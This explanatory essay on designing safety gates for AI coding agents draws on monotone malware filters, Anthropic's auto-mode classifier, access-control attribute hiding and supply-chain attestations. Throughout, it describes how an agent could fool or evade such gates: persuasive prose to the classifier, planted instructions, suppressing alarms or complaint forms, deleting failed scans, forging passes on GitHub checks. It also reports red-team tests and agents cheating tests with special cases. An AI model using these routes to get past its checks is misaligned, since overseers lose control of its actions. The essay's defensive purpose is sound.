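| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7% / 93.6% | 100% / 0% |

For malware, the constraint lowered accuracy by four to five points, mostly because the filters missed more malicious files. Accuracy fell about three times as much on the 2006 email. Perhaps the vocabulary of ordinary correspondence is a better clue than anything comparable in a program, so ignoring it lowers accuracy more.

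The 0.6% should have been zero. Fleshman and colleagues traced it to the padding that brings every file up to a fixed length. The network had learned to score padding as slightly suspicious, so a file's score could fall when added content replaced some of its padding. *Mal2GCN* (2021) later reported that other researchers had evaded the non-negative MalConv, and attributed this to a more basic fault in the layer that first converts each byte into a list of numbers. That layer, which the byte-sequence filter did not have, can lower the final score even if all of its weights are non-negative, so the network had never been monotone from end to end.

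Combining filters recovers most of the lost detection. Incer and colleagues blocked a file if either the ordinary or the monotone filter flagged it, and made each filter stricter about what it flagged to keep the pair's false-block rate at about 1%. The pair caught 73% of the malware, almost as much as the ordinary filter alone. An attacker can still evade the ordinary filter by adding features, but the pair catches 56% of the malware whatever the attacker adds. The pair also doesn't need to detect that an attack is under way, unlike Fleshman and colleagues' earlier suggestion of switching from an unconstrained model to a constrained one during an attack.

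### From Microsoft's antivirus to Android apps

Microsoft put monotone models into its Defender antivirus service in late 2018 and described the results in 2019. The monotone models caught less malware overall than its ordinary models, as researchers had predicted, so the company added them to the ordinary models instead of replacing those models. One monotone model blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is Microsoft's own count, and the company did not report how many harmless files the model blocked.

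Microsoft was stricter about signatures than Incer and colleagues. Its monotone models ignored signing certificates altogether, because some criminals had obtained them from the issuing authorities by impersonating legitimate businesses. The ransomware LockerGoga, for example, carried a valid signature that traced back to a trusted authority. A hand-checked list of well-known signers would exclude a newly invented company, but not someone who had stolen a listed company's key. How far a gate can rely on a third party's endorsement therefore depends on how that party decides whom to endorse.

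The accuracy lost by using monotone filters varies a great deal with the data. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), they averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) helps to explain the variation by proving that any robust filter is equivalent to a monotone filter applied to suitably processed features. So if an accurate and robust filter exists, some monotone filter performs equally well, and the loss comes from the features rather than the monotone rule.

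Herzog and colleagues tested this idea on 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store. They trained filters on apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and measured their performance from July 2022 to December 2024. An attacker with full knowledge of each filter could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one. More than 95% of the malware that each existing non-monotone filter had caught then got past it, except for one filter, where 64% did. The attack never succeeded against a monotone filter, and neither did four weaker attacks.

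Herzog and colleagues measured the filters by F1, a score that is high only if a filter catches most of the malware and raises few false alarms. Making three older designs monotone cut their F1 by 23%, 37% and 65%. The team's own design, MalSets, fell 20%, from 48.1 to 38.4 out of 100, but it started from a higher score and still beat ten of the twelve existing filters when nobody was attacking. When the attacker altered every malicious app and the filters learned from the altered apps, MalSets still scored 38.4, the highest of all.

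Two changes account for most of the improvement. MalSets scores each feature separately on 200 scales and keeps only the highest value on each, so a hundred harmless additions can't dilute one strong sign of malware. Only the last step, which combines the scales, needs non-negative weights. MalSets also reads every text string in an app, while the older filters read only 10,000 chosen in advance. The extra strings help because a monotone filter must score a harmless app at least as high as any malware whose visible features all appear in that app. By Herzog and colleagues' count, this limit affected 32% of the malware with the 10,000 chosen strings and 3% with all of them. A gate that must ignore favourable evidence can therefore recover some accuracy by looking for unfavourable evidence in more detail.

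MalSets offers no guarantee against an attacker who removes malicious features without breaking the malware, or one who corrupts the examples it learns from.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* extends the approach from a file's contents to its behaviour. The model reads a log of what a program does, and each new line can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious. A coding agent's list of commands resembles such a log, but a strictly monotone gate would work badly for it, because deleting a directory may be sabotage in one session and what the user asked for in another. The gate has to let the user's request lower the estimated probability of sabotage.

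### What auto mode's classifier reads

Anthropic described the design of auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the default mode for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code, both in the terminal and in VS Code.

The *classifier*, the second model that judges risky commands, reads only what the user has written and the agent's *tool calls*, which are the commands and other requests the agent sends to software. The surrounding program removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, and everything the agent says, including the descriptions it attaches to its commands.

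Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a branch was certainly its own. Anthropic also removes tool results because they are the main way for planted instructions to enter a session. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation" and the agent obeys, the classifier doesn't see the file but still has enough reason to block the upload, because the user never requested it.

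As a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell where information came from. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the ID up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in order to resist planted instructions.

Anthropic compared three versions of the input on its own tests:

| What the classifier reads | Result |
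|---|---|
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic adopted |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and the tool results | Worse at judging actions that overstepped the user's wishes |
| Tool calls only | Fewest false passes, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for |

The comparison with added text is the most direct evidence that a gate can decide better with less to read. Under Good's theorem, free evidence never makes decisions worse on average, but the theorem assumes that the reader gives every report its correct weight, and a language model may give a persuasive explanation far too much. But Anthropic gives no figures for either alternative, and it suggests two possible reasons for the drop, that the agent's own framing may have influenced the decisions and that a shorter transcript is easier to read. Because the larger version added both the agent's messages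 and the tool results, the comparison cannot show how much harm the messages did.

Auto mode goes further than a one-directional rule, because it also discards what the agent says against itself. If an agent wrote "this will also erase the backups, but it saves time", auto mode's classifier would not see the sentence. Agents do make such admissions when asked for a final report, and in Ghosh's experiment they admitted every special case they had written to cheat a test. A malware filter can set the weights of favourable features to zero and keep the rest. Nobody knows how to build the same restriction into a language model, since telling the model to count a text only against its author does not guarantee that it will.

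A company can get the same effect with two models, one that reads only the user's messages and the commands, and one that reads everything. The gate blocks if either objects. The agent could persuade the second model not to object, but this could never overrule an objection from the first. Incer and colleagues' pair of filters works the same way. Anthropic hints at this approach when it calls the classifier complementary to monitors that read a model's reasoning and might catch bad intentions behind harmless-looking actions.

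It already handles tool results similarly. A separate scanner checks them before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it detects a possible planted instruction. The scanner can make the agent more careful but cannot approve a command.

### The second stage can only clear

A second stage reviews the commands that the classifier's quick first stage blocked. It sees the same input but has time to reason. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised false passes among the 52 overreaching commands from 6.6% to 17%.

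Both figures were bound to move in those directions because the second stage receives only commands that the first has flagged, so it can turn "block" into "allow" but never the reverse. It works like an endorser, and its value depends on which commands it clears. Going by Anthropic's figures, it cleared about 95% of the harmless commands that reached it and about 11% of the overreaching ones.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous commands are. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 81 false blocks and adds about 0.1 false passes per 1,000 commands. It therefore does more good than harm unless a false pass is at least about 780 times as bad as a false block. The choice is easy for a scratch project, especially since a blocked agent usually finds another route, but it may not be for a production database. Anthropic advises people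 to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are that high.

The 17% is also rough because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. In a larger test of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the second stage raised the rate of false passes from 1.8% to 5.7%.

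### When the classifier misreads consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the change's recorded history. The request was genuine but did not cover this. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

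These errors come from favourable evidence that the gate kept. Removing the agent's arguments leaves the user's words as the main grounds for permission, and the classifier still has to decide what they cover. Its instructions deliberately define permission narrowly, so that anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

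Auto mode gives great weight to the user's messages, as outside researchers found by accident. *Ajar* (2026) compared several defences, and to include auto mode, the researchers had to make the agent propose particular tool calls. When they put the instruction to do so in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, auto mode allowed some calls and refused others. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, it allowed every call they presented. This may be right if the user wrote the message, but if the user pastes in a stranger's bug report, the stranger's words are also labelled as the user's.

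Anthropic protects that label in some places. When an agent hands part of its work to a helper agent, the helper receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be. Inside the helper's session, everything in the instruction would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task at the handover, while it is still recognisable as the agent's choice. This follows the low-water-mark rule, since an instruction that an agent wrote should not gain the user's authority by changing position.

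Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. Users who want such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This limit works like the ceiling in Zhang and Zhang's model, because no message during the session can raise it. Auto mode also protects users from their own earlier permissions by suspending rules broad enough to allow almost anything. In June 2026, about half of active users of the terminal version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were that broad.

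### Tests since August 2026

Anthropic published several new tests when it made auto mode the default in August 2026. In the best known, which Anthropic commissioned and a research vendor ran, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The classifier caught 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers caught 6 that the classifier had allowed. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have raised the share caught by only about half a percentage point over the classifier alone.

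The study shows that the classifier is far more reliable than a person clicking through a long series of requests, whose attention fades. It gives little evidence on whether removing the agent's prose helps, because it did not compare classifiers given different inputs. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which made them easier to catch for a gate that looks mainly at commands.

Among real user sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

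Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, ran a more informative trial. For two weeks it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for those that the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On those new attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

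So the classifier improved with more evidence, although it had done worse with the agent's messages and tool results. The difference probably depends on who supplies the evidence. An agent can write that a repository is private whether or not it is. If software checks the repository's setting, the agent would have to make the repository private to get that result, which would make the claim true.

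Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try planted instructions against auto mode. The company made 720 attempts on each of three recent Claude models, and none succeeded. But with auto mode switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so the gate contributed little to the result. Later in August, wunderwuzzi (2026), an outside security researcher, reported getting past auto mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

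### Watching what a command does

Even an honest reading of a command may not reveal its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent runs the project's standard cleaning command. The same request and command delete only the build files in one project but delete the source code in another, because a settings file in each project defines what "clean" means.

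The Caper system runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which outside addresses it tries to contact. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With six existing systems, including auto mode with a different model as its classifier, 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper, 7.8% did, and it blocked 1% of the safe twins. On a separate set of 682 tasks, Caper's rate of harm was 6.7%, compared with at least 14.8% for the others. Gates that relied on text tended to block both a dangerous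 task and its safe twin, because they could not distinguish the two from the text. Observing a command's effects reduced both harm and false blocks, whereas asking a model to predict them reduced only harm.

Caper's judge also reads the session's history, including shortened tool results that auto mode would remove, and is told to treat all of it as evidence, not as instructions. This leaves it more open to persuasion than auto mode's classifier, but it can check a misleading account against a record of what happened. Caper can undo changes only inside its copy of the workspace, so it switches off outside connections during the trial run, and commands that need one can't finish.

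### Claims of fact and claims of permission

Malware filters and auto mode both do better when they ignore favourable material that the judged party can write for itself. Auto mode did worse when Anthropic also removed the user's messages, because those carried real authorisation. The difference is whether the gate can get the same information elsewhere. A gate can check what a command does by reading or running it, so it loses little by ignoring the agent's description. But reading or running the command doesn't show whether the user wanted the result. Permission exists only because somebody with the authority gave it, and a gate that discards the messages in which they gave it has no other evidence that they did.

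An agent's text can mix useful information with false claims, so a gate should neither trust it outright nor discard it. Suppose the evaluation server raises an alarm because an update to the coding agent sends crash reports to an outside address. The agent writes in its summary that the company's privacy team approved this address last month. If the gate accepts that claim unchecked, the agent can get past any alarm by inventing an approval. If the gate ignores the claim and doesn't investigate further, it may hold back an update that the responsible people have already accepted.

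The gate can instead use the summary only to decide what to look for. It searches for the approval in the privacy team's own records, which neither the agent nor the product team can edit, and checks that the approval names this address and this kind of data. If it finds a matching record, it relies on that and gives the agent's word no weight. If it finds none, it keeps the alarm, so the agent gains nothing by lying. Checking the scope matters as much as finding the approval, because many of auto mode's misses came from treating a real approval as covering more than it did. Permission to send crash reports, for example, would not cover an update that attaches the user's source code to them.

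## What should a missing signal count as?

A malware filter can ignore harmless features because its attacker can't easily remove the harmful ones without breaking the program. A release gate's alarms are easier to remove because they are messages, which somebody may be able to block. Under the one-directional rule, a forger who suppresses the only alarm gets the update through without forging any pass reports. The gate therefore needs a rule for missing signals, since carrying on as if nothing were wrong would let this forger succeed.

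### Hiding an employer

Older computer systems decide who may open a file by looking up the user's name. A system that serves strangers has to decide from *attributes*, such as the user's role or employer. A request is then a set of name-value pairs, and the same attribute can appear twice, for example when a user has two jobs. Crampton and Morisset (2011) showed in *PTaCL* how a user can exploit this.

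In Crampton and Morisset's example, company A lets its staff read its confidential files unless they also work for its direct competitor, B. The company combines its rules by *deny-overrides*, under which one "deny" outweighs any number of "allows". If a user's request lists both employers, the system refuses it. If she hides her job at B, the system lets her read the files, which Crampton and Morisset call a partial attribute-hiding attack. They argue that the system must not allow a request that hides both employers either.

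A one-directional gate treats alarms by deny-overrides, so it has the same weakness. It is also common in access control. XACML, the best-known standard language for access rules, ignores any rule that does not apply to a request, so a user can disable a rule by hiding the attribute that would trigger it. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (Crampton and Morisset, 2012) reports that Tschantz and Krishnamurthi had already shown that a user of XACML 2.0 can get a more favorable decision by supplying less information.

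### Monotonicity in the evidence

Let E be the set of signals that reach a gate and D(E) its decision. The gate is *monotone in the evidence* if, for every smaller set E′ ⊆ E,

D(E′) = allow implies D(E) = allow

A gate is monotone in the evidence if removing a signal never turns "block" into "allow". Zhang, Zheng and Yang proved a different property, monotonicity in trust labels, which means that lowering a signal's label never turns "block" into "allow". A one-directional gate is monotone in labels but not in the evidence, because deleting an alarm can change its decision to "allow".

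Under this definition, removing a signal never opens the gate, so adding a signal never closes it. This conflicts with the one-directional rule, which exists so that an additional alarm can close the gate. No gate can satisfy both while alarms are optional. Company A has the same problem because it wants to allow a request that lists A but refuse one that lists A and B, and removing B from the second request produces the first.

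Instead of waiting for alarms, the gate can require each channel to send one report covering everything it received. A channel with no complaints must still report that, so nobody can make twelve complaints look like none by deleting the report. If a report is missing, the gate blocks.

### Keeping both possible decisions

Crampton and Morisset's policy language, PTaCL, gives every condition three possible values. The condition "works for B" is *match* if the request lists B, *no match* if it lists only other employers, and *missing* if it lists no employer. When the value is *missing*, PTaCL computes one decision as if the rule applied and another as if it did not, and keeps both.

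Suppose the policy refuses anyone who works for B and allows everyone else. A request that lists no employer produces the set {allow, deny}, which the system must turn into one decision. Crampton and Morisset's guarantees require it to do so *conservatively*, allowing a request only if the set contains just "allow". The system therefore refuses this request.

This defeats the user who hides both employers but not the one who hides only B, because a request that lists only A gives "no match", and the system allows it. Crampton and Morisset have two answers. The first is to assume that the server supplying employers returns either all of them or none. Under that assumption, if the policy marks no attribute as optional, hiding an attribute can only make a condition "missing". They proved that this can only enlarge the set of possible decisions, which never helps the user under the conservative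 reading. They warn that the assumption may fail where the company has little control over the servers.

Their other answer, Theorem 7 in the paper, drops this assumption and restricts the policy instead. Rank the three values in the order missing < no match < match. Hiding attributes must never raise the value of a condition, which is true of any condition built without negation. The policy may combine its rules with "and" plus either "not" or "deny by default", but not both. Then for a full request q and any reduced version q′ ⊆ q,

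⟦p⟧(q′) = {allow} implies ⟦p⟧(q) = {allow}

where ⟦p⟧(q) is the set of decisions that policy p could give. If the system allows the reduced request, it would have allowed the full one too, so the user gains nothing by hiding attributes.

Without the ban on using both operators, a policy could allow a request just because a rule did not apply. "Deny by default" turns "this rule does not apply" into "deny", and "not" can turn that "deny" into "allow". A user can easily stop a rule from applying by hiding an attribute. The theorem doesn't help with company A's original rule, because no policy that gives the decisions A wants can meet its conditions. A needs a complete list of employers from somebody other than the user.

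### Searching a policy for the hole

A company can check for this weakness automatically. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, call a policy *resistant* if adding information to an allowed request never changes the decision. They imagine an organisation in which nobody may review a document by someone of the same nationality. For a document by an Austrian, it might use either of two policies:

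| Nationalities in the request | Refuse Austrians, allow everyone else | Allow the French, refuse everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecided | Undecided |
| French | Allow | Allow |
| Austrian | Refuse | Refuse |
| French and Austrian | Refuse | Allow |

The first policy is not resistant, because a reviewer with both nationalities can get in by hiding the Austrian one. The second is resistant, because a reviewer who hides a nationality can lose access but never gain it. But it lets in the French-Austrian reviewer, whom the organisation meant to keep out. A resistant policy prevents reviewers from gaining access by hiding information, but it can still be the wrong policy.

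Their tool, ATRAP, searches for pairs of requests that break the rule. With 193 possible nationalities there are 2¹⁹³ sets, but most are equivalent. The first policy mentions only Austria, so any one other nationality can represent the rest, and four sets are enough. The tool also needs to remove only one attribute at a time, because if removing several turns a refusal into permission, one of the individual removals must have done it.

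Of 300 randomly generated policies, 252 were resistant. When ATRAP finds no counter-example, it tries to build a proof that a separate program can check. It succeeded for all 957 resistant policies in a set of 1,000 very small ones, but for only 503 of the 861 resistant policies in a set of larger ones. Griesmayer and Morisset acknowledge that real policies may be quite different from random ones.

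The same search takes little compute for the coding agent's gate. Each of the five signals can be a pass, an alarm or missing, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations and 810 ways to remove one signal from one of them. Suppose the gate requires a pass from the evaluation server and the approver's signature, and blocks on any alarm. Twelve of the 810 removals turn "block" into "allow". In each case, the removed signal was the only alarm, and it came from the test log, the AI reviewer or the complaint form.

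### Requiring a pass in software supply chains

Software companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to install a program that somebody else built. in-toto is an open framework for *attestations*, which are verifiable claims about how people and tools produced a piece of software. Its specification recommends that policies follow a *monotonic principle*, which means that ignoring an attestation, or a field inside one, "will never turn a DENY decision into an ALLOW". For example, it advises denying software unless it has a "no vulnerabilities" attestation, instead of denying software that has a "has vulnerabilities" attestation.

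The principle also matters when nothing is forged. A program must ignore fields it does not recognise, so that old programs can read attestations in a newer format. Suppose a new version of a scanner adds a field to record that it skipped half of the files. An older gate would ignore the field and accept a scan it should reject, so the principle rules out such a field.

For the coding agent, the gate can either block an update if a failed scan is present or block it unless a passed scan from a trusted scanner is present. The first rule lets an update through if the agent deletes the failed scan or if nobody scanned the update at all. The second rule blocks the update in both cases. The passed scan must come from a trusted scanner because an agent that can delete a failed scan may also be able to write a passed one.

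The second rule is monotone, so a failed scan cannot outweigh a passed one, and the agent could again submit only its best run. The scanner should instead issue a single verdict for each build, covering every scan it ran.

SLSA, a specification for securing software supply chains, likewise advises companies to require explicit attestations rather than assume that software came from the official build server because only that server has permission to publish. That assumption relies on access settings that, according to SLSA, are almost impossible to get right and keep right.

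### Records of what an agent did

Kainan and Hershman apply the idea to code that agents write. Their design uses a signed record in in-toto's format to tie each code change to logs of the agent sessions that produced it. Before a merge or a deployment, the gate looks up the record for that exact change. It blocks the change if the record is missing, the signature is invalid or a session log no longer matches its fingerprint in the record. If a company requires a human reviewer, the gate also blocks any change whose record doesn't name one.

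A record can still pass every check when a session is missing from it. If a change took three sessions and the software that collects the logs captured only two, the record lists two and passes. The design therefore depends on a collector that captures every session and that the agent cannot access. A company could also compare the number of sessions in its records with the number on its model supplier's bill. Kainan and Hershman describe the components of the system but report no results from running it.

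The platform a gate runs on can also turn a missing result into a pass. GitHub, where many teams store and review code, lets a team require a check to pass before code is merged, but Kainan and Hershman warn that a skipped check meets the requirement. GitHub's *status checks* confirms that a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge, even when the check is required. GitHub's *troubleshooting required status checks* adds that a "neutral" result also counts as success. An agent that can edit the settings for when a scan runs might therefore get past the scan by making GitHub skip it. To prevent this, the check has to run every time and report a failure when it finds no evidence.

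That may not be enough for a coding agent, because anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can set the result of any check. An agent with that access could mark the scan as passed. The company needs a second gate, outside the repository, that requires the scanner's signature.

### Sending gaps to a person

Missing evidence does not have to mean a refusal. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a gate for the actions of company AI agents that has a third outcome, review by a person. Its order of priority is

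deny > review > allow

The gate denies an action if any rule forbids it. Otherwise, it sends the action to review if a rule calls for review, if required evidence is missing or unacceptable, or if no rule covers the action. It allows all other actions. Evidence must be of the required type, so ten weak documents cannot replace one approved change record.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues state a form of monotonicity in which removing a required piece of evidence cannot turn "review" into "allow", provided no rule forbids the action. This does not cover facts that would trigger a "deny". For example, if the agent can hide a file's "secret" label, the rule against sending secrets outside may no longer match, and another rule may then allow the action.

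Contradictory evidence is another problem. The gate is supposed to send an action to review when two documents conflict. Suppose one test report says a database change can be undone and another says it cannot. If the agent submits only the favourable report, the gate has no contradiction to detect and may allow the change. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' broader claim that removing evidence can never create a new "allow" therefore seems too strong, unless a trusted system supplies all the reports.

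In 60,000 artificial cases, the gate allowed nothing that it should have stopped. With the check for required evidence switched off, it wrongly allowed 29% of all cases. The cases came from a generator whose correct answers followed the same logic as the gate, so the result mainly shows that this design relies heavily on the evidence check.

A second test used 150 cases that two people had judged independently, without seeing the gate's decisions. The gate again made no false passes, but it sent to review 30 of the 80 actions that both people would have allowed. Gemma 4 31B, a language model given the same cases, also made no false passes. It made four errors, sending to review one of those 80 actions and three that both people would have denied.

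Sending actions with missing evidence to a human reviewer also lets a forger fill the review queue by suppressing evidence for many harmless actions. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that overloaded teams start to bypass the gate or approve actions mechanically. A reviewer should therefore try to obtain the missing evidence, and should not be allowed to approve the action without it.

### Silencing the complaint form

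Suppose the update to the coding agent deletes users' files under a condition that the evaluation server never tests. The server reports a pass, and the approver reads only that report and signs. Twelve early users lose files and complain.

The gate can either block if a complaint arrives, or block unless the complaints analyst reports that the form worked throughout the trial and no complaint is open. To support this report, the form numbers every message in order, and the analyst's software sends a test complaint every hour. If the form is down, the test complaint does not arrive. If somebody deletes messages 5 to 16, the numbering jumps from 4 to 17 when the next test complaint arrives.

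| What happened during the trial | Block if a complaint arrives | Block unless the analyst reports no problem |
|---|---|---|
| The form worked and nobody complained | Allow | Allow |
| Twelve complaints arrived | Block | Block |
| Somebody closed the form before the twelve users could complain | Allow | Block |
| Somebody deleted the twelve complaints | Allow | Block |
| The form broke by accident and nobody had a complaint | Allow | Block |

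A more selective attack could still get past the second gate. The agent runs on the users' machines, so it might discard complaints that mention lost files and let the test complaints through. The test complaints therefore need to resemble real ones and come from ordinary users' machines. The analyst should also report how many people used the update, because a lack of complaints from only three users is weak evidence.

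A gate that weighs all its evidence also gains from the analyst's report. Suppose 5% of safe updates draw a complaint and 10% of unsafe ones draw none. The form closes by accident in 2% of trials, and somebody closes it deliberately for half of the unsafe updates. If the gate cannot tell a closed form from an open one, silence is only 1.7 times as likely with a safe update as with an unsafe one. The same is true of a pass from a check whose alarms somebody forges half the time. If the gate can tell them apart, silence from a working form is 19 times as likely with a safe update, and a closed form is about 25 times as likely with an unsafe one.

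A missing signal can be a stronger warning than an ordinary alarm, but only if the channel rarely fails on its own. If the form breaks in 30% of trials and somebody closes it for only 5% of unsafe updates, a closed form favours "unsafe" by a factor of just 1.1. A forger who knows that the gate checks for closures may also stop closing the form. Silence from a working form would then carry a factor of 9.5.

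### When a trusted source goes down

As the last row of the table shows, requiring positive evidence means that a fault at a trusted source blocks every update, including harmless ones. If the gate needs reports from five sources, and each is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available 95% of the time. Outages would close the gate for about 18 days a year. A release can often wait a day, but if the gate checks individual actions, an outage would stop every agent in the company at once.

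An attacker can deliberately knock the evaluation server offline. This may be much easier than forging the server's signature, and it delays security fixes as effectively as a false complaint. Supply-chain standards offer limited help. SLSA prioritizes protection against tampering over availability and does not directly address service outages.

If the test server signs a pass for one exact build, the gate can check that signature later, even while the server is down. An outage then delays only builds that the server has not yet tested. But the server's operators may discover that a test was faulty and withdraw the pass, and an attacker could stop the withdrawal from reaching the gate. Each pass should therefore expire, so that this attack works only until the expiry date. A pass that lasts a day limits the attack more than one that lasts a month, but an outage of more than a day would then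 block every build.

A second evaluation server would help more. If the gate accepts a pass from either server and each is independently down 1% of the time, both are down only 0.01% of the time. Removing either server's pass still cannot open the gate. But a forger now has to deceive only the weaker server, and the gate could open on one server's pass after someone has suppressed the other's alarm. To prevent that, the gate can require each server to report either a result or a signed notice that it did not test the build. A server that is completely down can send neither, so somebody with no stake in the release then has to confirm the outage.

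## How much harmless work do one-directional rules block?

A gate that requires a report from every channel blocks even harmless work whenever one of them fails. If any single check can block work, a false alarm from one check is also enough, and each added check makes a false alarm more likely.

### The arithmetic of many vetoes

Suppose k independent checks can each block an update, and each wrongly blocks a harmless one with probability a. The update gets through only if every check lets it through, so the gate wrongly blocks it with probability

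1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

If each check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless updates (a = 2%), ten independent checks together block 18% and twenty block 33%. The total is lower if the checks tend to block the same harmless updates. To reduce the total for ten independent checks to 2%, the company would have to loosen each one until it wrongly blocks only 0.2%, and each would then probably miss more real faults.

Each added check also prevents less harm than the one before. Consider the company whose updates are safe 90 times in 100, and for which a false pass does as much harm as ten false blocks. Suppose each check catches half of the unsafe updates that reach it. Per 100 updates, the fifth check prevents as much harm as 3.1 false blocks would do, and causes 1.7 new ones. The sixth prevents as much harm as 1.56 false blocks would do, but causes 1.63, so the company should stop at five checks.

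When a gate judges each action separately, false blocks add up over a session. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands. If its errors are independent, about a third of sessions with 100 harmless commands contain at least one false block. The agent can often work around it.

### Why labels sink

The same arithmetic applies to trust under the low-water-mark rule. If one in ten of the documents an agent reads comes from an untrusted source, the chance that the agent still has its original label is 48% after seven documents and 12% after twenty. Once the label drops, it stays down. Researchers call this *label creep*. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that it can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe, automatic ways to relax labels.

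*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes an add-on that let Linux users try the rule on their own machines. It sorted everything on a computer into two levels. System programs and their settings were high, while the network, downloads and users' own files were low. The add-on demoted any high program that read low data, and a demoted program could no longer change high files or send signals to high programs.

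Fraser wanted protection that typical users would accept, and an accidental trial suggests that he came close. He reinstalled LOMAC on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell anyone. The chief scientist, who used the machine only lightly during that time, noticed nothing for 11 days, until Fraser mentioned it.

LOMAC was unobtrusive largely because of where Fraser drew the line between the levels. The high files were mostly ones that Linux already stopped ordinary users from changing, so LOMAC seldom refused them anything new. Administrators would have noticed much more, and Fraser had to exempt several programs from demotion:

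- *pump*, which changes the computer's network settings on instructions from a remote server
- *syslogd*, which copies messages from low programs into the high system log
- *sshd*, which lets administrators log in from elsewhere
- *lup*, which copies a low file, such as a downloaded update, into the high area, presumably after an administrator has checked it

All four programs exist to carry outside information into the protected part of the system, which the rule forbids. LOMAC would have blocked this necessary work without the exemptions, but exempting the programs meant that an attacker who took over one while it ran at the high level could do as much damage as if LOMAC were absent.

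LOMAC still blocked some harmless work. It treated everything in the shared folder for temporary files as low, so programs that depend on such files, including a widely used compiler, could not run at the high level. An early version with three levels protected more files but made people run separate text editors for files at different levels, and Fraser dropped the three-level design from the later version.

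### Losing access halfway through a job

Demotion can also stop a program from writing to a file it already has open. Suppose a program opens a high file, writes half of its results, and then reads a low file. The rule demotes the program, and its next write to the high file fails. This is called *self-revocation*, and applications are not written to handle such failures, according to Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*.

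The laboratory, at Stony Brook University, published a fix called SRFD in 2014. SRFD works out in advance which reads would lead to self-revocation and stops the program from opening the low file. LOMAC had tackled the problem through groups of related processes. SRFD instead follows the flow of information, so it can also handle programs that exchange data through sockets, which are connections between programs.

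The program still can't do both, but the refusal comes at a point where it can recover. In the running example, an AI reviewer that had already opened the release record would be blocked from opening the coding agent's summary, so it could still record a verdict. The difference matters more for an agent moving a customer database, because losing write access halfway through could leave the data split between two places.

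### FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner

Labels fall quickly in a language-model agent because the model reads its whole context at once. Microsoft acknowledges that, with the feature it added to its Agent Framework in May 2026, one untrusted bug report lowers the label for the rest of the run unless someone explicitly drops the report. The company is considering letting labels decay, but that would be safe only if the report had also stopped influencing the agent, and the agent's later messages may repeat what the report said.

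The feature is based on FIDES, a system designed by Costa and colleagues. In FIDES, the *planner*, the model that chooses the agent's actions, does not have to read untrusted text. Each piece of data has one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another for secrecy. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the planner only the name.

Suppose a user asks the planner to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The planner tells a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored emails. FIDES stores the summary under a new name, and the planner sends it without reading it. A malicious email can still distort the summary, but it cannot make the planner send something to a stranger.

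Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the model and no attack under way, the agents finished these shares of the tasks:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
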